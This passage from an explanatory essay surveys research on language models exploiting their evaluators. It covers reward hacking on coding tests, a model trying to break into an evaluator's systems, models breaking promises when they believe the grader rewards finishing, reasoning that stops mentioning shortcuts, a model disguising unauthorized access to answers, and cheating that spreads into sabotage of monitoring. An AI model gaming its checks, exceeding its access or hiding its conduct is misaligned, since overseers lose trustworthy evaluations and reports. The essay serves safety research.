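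Such incidents don't show how often models exploit their evaluators, and newer agents have internet access and hours to work, which the early ones lacked. But the incidents do show that models can now carry out far more elaborate exploits than earlier models could have managed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat in tests of hacking skill, where models had to stay within set rules (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). Every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

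AISI points out that the harm from cheating could grow even if its rate doesn't, because more capable models may find more damaging ways to cheat. Its figures are lower bounds, since its monitor can miss attempts. If stronger models hide their cheating better, the true rate could rise while the detected rate stays flat.

### Neither gibberish nor persuasion

These exploits look like valid work but rely on a gap in the check. They aren't gibberish, and most don't work by persuading anyone, so they don't fully match either side of the dispute between Gleave and Greenblatt.

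Whether a careful rater would reject the work depends on what the rater sees. Someone who reads a program with hard-coded answers for the test cases would reject it. A solution copied from a project's history may be correct, so someone who sees only the finished code would approve it. Only the record of the agent's work would reveal the copying. A developer who wants working code may not mind, but one who is measuring the model's ability would draw the wrong conclusion, and one who is training it would reward the wrong behavior.

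On balance, the exploits are more like reward model errors than exploitation of human misjudgment, because an informed person would usually reject them and better checks can stop them. Thaman reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting file access and tightening checks, with almost no loss of successful work. This supports Greenblatt's expectation that developers can correct exploits once they find them.

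But corrections can leave other routes open. Luo and colleagues repaired one task by removing the protected material from the project's history, but another copy remained, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed that copy too, none of the new attempts reached the material. Better tests don't always help either. When agents in *SpecBench* could see tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler.

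The exploits also weaken the argument that evaluator failures appear early, in weak models, and are easy to remove. Frontier models in 2026 were still finding flaws in their evaluators, including some that earlier models had not used. This is closer to Gleave's prediction, although he was mainly concerned with learned evaluators, whose errors may be harder to find and fix than an exposed file.

Some exploits come close to persuasion. Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor the records of their experiment for cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on self-contained problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted its instructions and justified it as necessary for compatibility with older software. The monitor accepted the explanation, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse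 or misunderstood the task. In one test by Roth and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it.

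## When does exploiting a judge become deception?

A policy can mislead a judge without representing the judge at all. It becomes deception when the policy gives a false output because it predicts that the judge will accept it, and the case is clearer if the policy also hides that reason. In experiments from 2026, language models learned to predict their judges and acted on those predictions, mostly in coding tasks. There is less evidence that models hide this on purpose. (A judge here is whatever decides the score, whether a person, a reward model or a set of tests.)

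### Accident, prediction and concealment

A policy may write the earlier summary, which falsely calls the bridge safe and cites page 31, only because confident summaries with page numbers happened to earn approval in training. Another policy may write it because it predicts that a hurried rater will check only that page. If someone then asks the second policy why it left out the corroded cables, and it answers that the report was unclear about them, it is also concealing its choice.

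The summary earns the same score whichever kind of policy wrote it, so we can't use the score to tell the policies apart. But they would behave differently if they learned that raters now had a whole afternoon. The policy that had only picked up a habit would keep citing page 31, while the one that was predicting the rater would write something else.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes both routes. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search for actions that would lead him to vote for her.

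Even a weak policy can stumble on a misleading output through trial and error, which requires only a score. Predicting how the judge will respond requires knowledge of the judge, including its mistakes. To conceal something deliberately, the policy must also anticipate what the judge would object to and what it could find out. Prediction and deliberate concealment should therefore become more common as policies grow more capable, if training rewards them.

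Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2022 that if a company trained a powerful model with human feedback on many kinds of tasks and took only the obvious precautions, the model would learn to deceive the people judging it. People misjudge some outputs in predictable ways, so on some tasks a deceptive output scores higher than an honest one. A model that plans well and understands how it is trained can recognize those tasks. If it deceives people only on those tasks, it will score higher than a model that is always honest, and training favors whatever scores higher.

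Christiano's worry was broader. A policy that wants influence, for whatever reason, will also try to score well, because a good score is a way to get influence. He didn't know how often training would produce such policies. They seem likely because many different goals could lead a policy to seek influence. But training changes a policy gradually, so the policy might acquire roughly the right goal before it could plan well enough to benefit from seeking influence.

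Both arguments describe behavior that training would reward, but neither shows that training will produce it. Cotra's argument also depends on there being tasks where no honest output scores as well as a deceptive one. In the reading experiments, accuracy rose with the reward once the policy and the reward model had access to the whole story.

### Can penalties make honesty pay?

Developers can also catch deception and penalize it. Suppose that a deceptive output scores 1 if the judge misses it and −P if the judge catches it, which happens with probability q. The best honest output scores 0.6. Deception then pays only if

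(1 − q) − q · P > 0.6

which means that q must be below 0.4 / (1 + P). If P is 1, the judge has to catch more than 20% of deceptive outputs to make honesty the better policy. If P is 9, catching 4% is enough. So a judge that misses 19 lies out of 20 can still make honesty pay, provided the penalty is large.

Large penalties also reduce the average reward for honesty, because judges sometimes mistake honest outputs for lies. If the judge wrongly penalizes 2% of honest outputs by the same 9 points, the average reward for honesty is only about 0.41, and the judge must catch about 6% of lies instead of 4%.

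The argument also assumes that the policy can't tell where the judge is likely to catch it. Suppose P is 9 and the judge catches 10% of lies overall, but 48% on a fifth of the tasks and only 0.5% on the rest. A policy that can't distinguish the two groups of tasks does best by being honest on all of them, while one that can does best by lying on the four-fifths where the judge rarely catches lies. Models trained on simulated users' ratings learned a similar distinction, behaving badly only toward the users who rewarded it.

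Christiano wrote that attempts to suppress influence-seeking rely on an "epistemic advantage" over the policy. Without that advantage, a developer who rewards policies for seeming honest will get policies that seem honest, whether or not they are. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra writes that she expects this kind of training to lead eventually to an AI takeover, even if developers test for unintended behavior and change the training to eliminate it. Her forecast depends on how well the tests detect such behavior as models grow more capable.

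A 2025 forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, proposes an experiment that would help settle this. Researchers would penalize a policy for exploits a weak evaluator can spot, then use a stronger evaluator to check whether subtler exploits had declined too. If they had, imperfect detection might be enough to teach honesty. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually replace the invented numbers above.

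### Learning what the tests accept

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for when a policy begins to understand its judge. They used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model saw only the problem statements, and its reward depended on an incomplete set of tests with three planted flaws. A complete set of tests, not used in this training, recorded whether the programs really worked.

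The score on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. The score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%.

Throughout training, the researchers showed the model finished programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what might let a wrong program pass. Other language models scored its answers. The model became noticeably better at judging correctness around step 27, at predicting test results around step 47, and at explaining the tests' flaws around step 103. Sustained cheating, in which at least a quarter of its programs passed the flawed tests but failed nearly all the complete ones, began around step 164.

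Isolated exploits appeared earlier. At step 40, the model solved a sorting problem with an object that counted as equal to any answer, and its written reasoning mistakenly treated this as a valid solution. At step 80, it used the same trick but wasn't sure it counted. At step 140, it gave the same output deliberately, writing that the program didn't solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

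This example was typical. On a fixed set of cheating programs, the share that the model's reasoning treated as correct fell from 82% to 14% between steps 40 and 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%.

The model's answers also helped predict how much it would cheat later. Some saved versions that cheated less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but did poorly on the questions reached only 25%. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with the three abilities, cheating fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary coding accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the model was using its knowledge of the tests to cheat, although the suppression also made more of its programs fail outright.

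In another part of the experiment, around step 180, when the model was cheating about 40% of the time, the researchers began scoring a copy of it with the complete tests, which rewarded honesty. Within 20 steps the copy was cheating 6% of the time, and later 3%, but it could still explain the flaws in the original tests almost as well as before. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating resumed within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

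It is unsurprising that the copy relearned these exploits quickly, since it had practiced them before. Still, the result supports both sides. Reliable detection made the policy honest, as the counterargument predicts, but only while the detection lasted.

The experiment covered only programming, and the researchers planted the flaws. A person's mistakes are probably much harder to predict than a fixed set of tests, so a policy might need far more capability or training to learn them.

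### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI ran the kind of test that the bridge example suggests. They changed what a model believed about its judge and observed whether the model's behavior changed too. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

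They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one harmless coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users preferred the alternative, such as double quotation marks. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model that aimed to please users might have assumed that users shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the statement as a test.

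Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly on average, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents put those three in conflict with one another, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. The trend toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but weaker or uncertain on some others.

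The researchers then tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

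Højmark and colleagues compare rates on the style tests by their log-odds, so that a change near 0% or 100% isn't understated. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the gap is

ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

By this measure, the gap in promise-breaking grew from 0.75 to 4.2. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty doubled the odds of a broken promise early in the run and multiplied them by 68 late in the run. The same contrast appeared in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports.

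The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. Only the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. This also supports the claim that a judge who rewards honesty can get it. But a model that is honest for this reason may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading honesty.

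Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to follow the grader. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style of code, one of these models shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The other model shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned.

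This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a policy act on its beliefs about a judge, but it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. However, they can't rule out that the documents changed more than the beliefs they targeted.

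### Silence about shortcuts

A model that exploits its judge may still be open about it. A commenter on the 2025 forum post thought models of the time probably weren't deliberately dishonest, since they would likely admit to an exploit if pressed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models try to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, which would be closer to deception. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, describes the pattern as still "somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like a motive to do well in training and evaluations.

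Training can also make a model less open by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

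During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in omissions.

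If the signs of cheating rose in proportion to actual shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming slightly rarer.

Training penalized reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, so the model produced less of it. This could happen even if the model didn't know that anyone was reading, so it may not have been hiding anything on purpose. But the penalty also removed evidence that developers would need to tell an accidental exploit from a deliberate one.

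That evidence is incomplete even without a penalty. In the programming experiment with planted flaws, the model's written reasoning omitted about a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed when questioned directly.

Højmark and colleagues cite a clearer case of concealment, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and disguised this in its submission. Its stated reason, that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", was a prediction of how someone would react. A single case can't show how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

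### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

A policy that learns to fool a set of tests might go on to deceive people. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat greatly increased other unintended behavior, including deception, disruption of monitoring, and sabotage of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removed this behavior from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks.

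The result supports Gleave's view that rewarded exploits can damage a policy's general behavior, which Greenblatt doubted. It is weaker evidence for Gleave's worry that a penalized policy will keep misbehaving where raters can't see, because what the model learned from feedback on conversations may not have carried over to other tasks.

Cheating does less damage of this kind if the developer has permitted it. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. Rogero reports that this worked better than other remedies but has gaps, and that researchers don't understand well why it works. It may work because a permitted exploit doesn't teach the model to separate what earns reward from what its developers want.

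Beigi, Jin and Huang found a related pattern in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They gave each saved version of their programming model non-coding questions that can reveal harmful attitudes. The versions that best understood the flaws in the tests also gave the most misaligned answers, and this understanding explained 77% of the variation in misalignment between versions. Both measures rose during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one caused the other, although the understanding came about 45 steps before the misalignment.

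If these results hold more widely, exploits that fool only an automated judge could prepare a policy to deceive people, even if developers remove every exploit before release.

### Could a policy look for its reward model's quirks?

Gao and colleagues warned that a policy that understood its reward model could look for that model's errors on purpose instead of finding them by chance.

Some early evidence suggests that models will use a quirk once they know about it. Højmark and colleagues used documents that only described an arbitrary preference for single quotation marks. No reward taught the model to follow this preference, yet the late version of o3 often did. In another example, chosen for its clarity, a version of o3 found a grading script that checked for a particular pattern and added the pattern to a program where it had no purpose. They also describe an earlier experiment in which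 Marks and colleagues (2025) used similar documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly.

In all these cases, the model read about the quirk instead of working it out. Predicting an unknown error in a particular reward model would be much harder. The gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers came from a search that used the reward model's scores as feedback, and nothing suggests that a policy could have found those strings by reasoning alone. But a policy may have read about biases toward length or confident wording, because researchers have published many papers on them.

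The KL penalty would also be weaker against a quirk described in the reference policy's training data. At 10 nats per token, a string of 26 garbled tokens has to score 26 points above the alternatives before a policy trained with β = 0.1 favors it. But if the reference policy was trained on text about the string and would use it once in 1,000 answers, an advantage of 0.69 points is enough.

A policy that understood the whole training process would probably gain little from gibberish, at least where people regularly check its outputs. It would get more reward over time from errors that those people also miss. The same understanding that lets a policy exploit its reward model could therefore lead it to exploit human misjudgment instead.

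Højmark and colleagues' method could test this. Researchers could teach a model about two quirks of its reward model, one that a human rater would notice and one that the rater would miss, then vary whether the model expects a rater to check its work. If expecting a check makes it stop exploiting the noticeable quirk but not the other, it is taking both the reward model and the rater into account.
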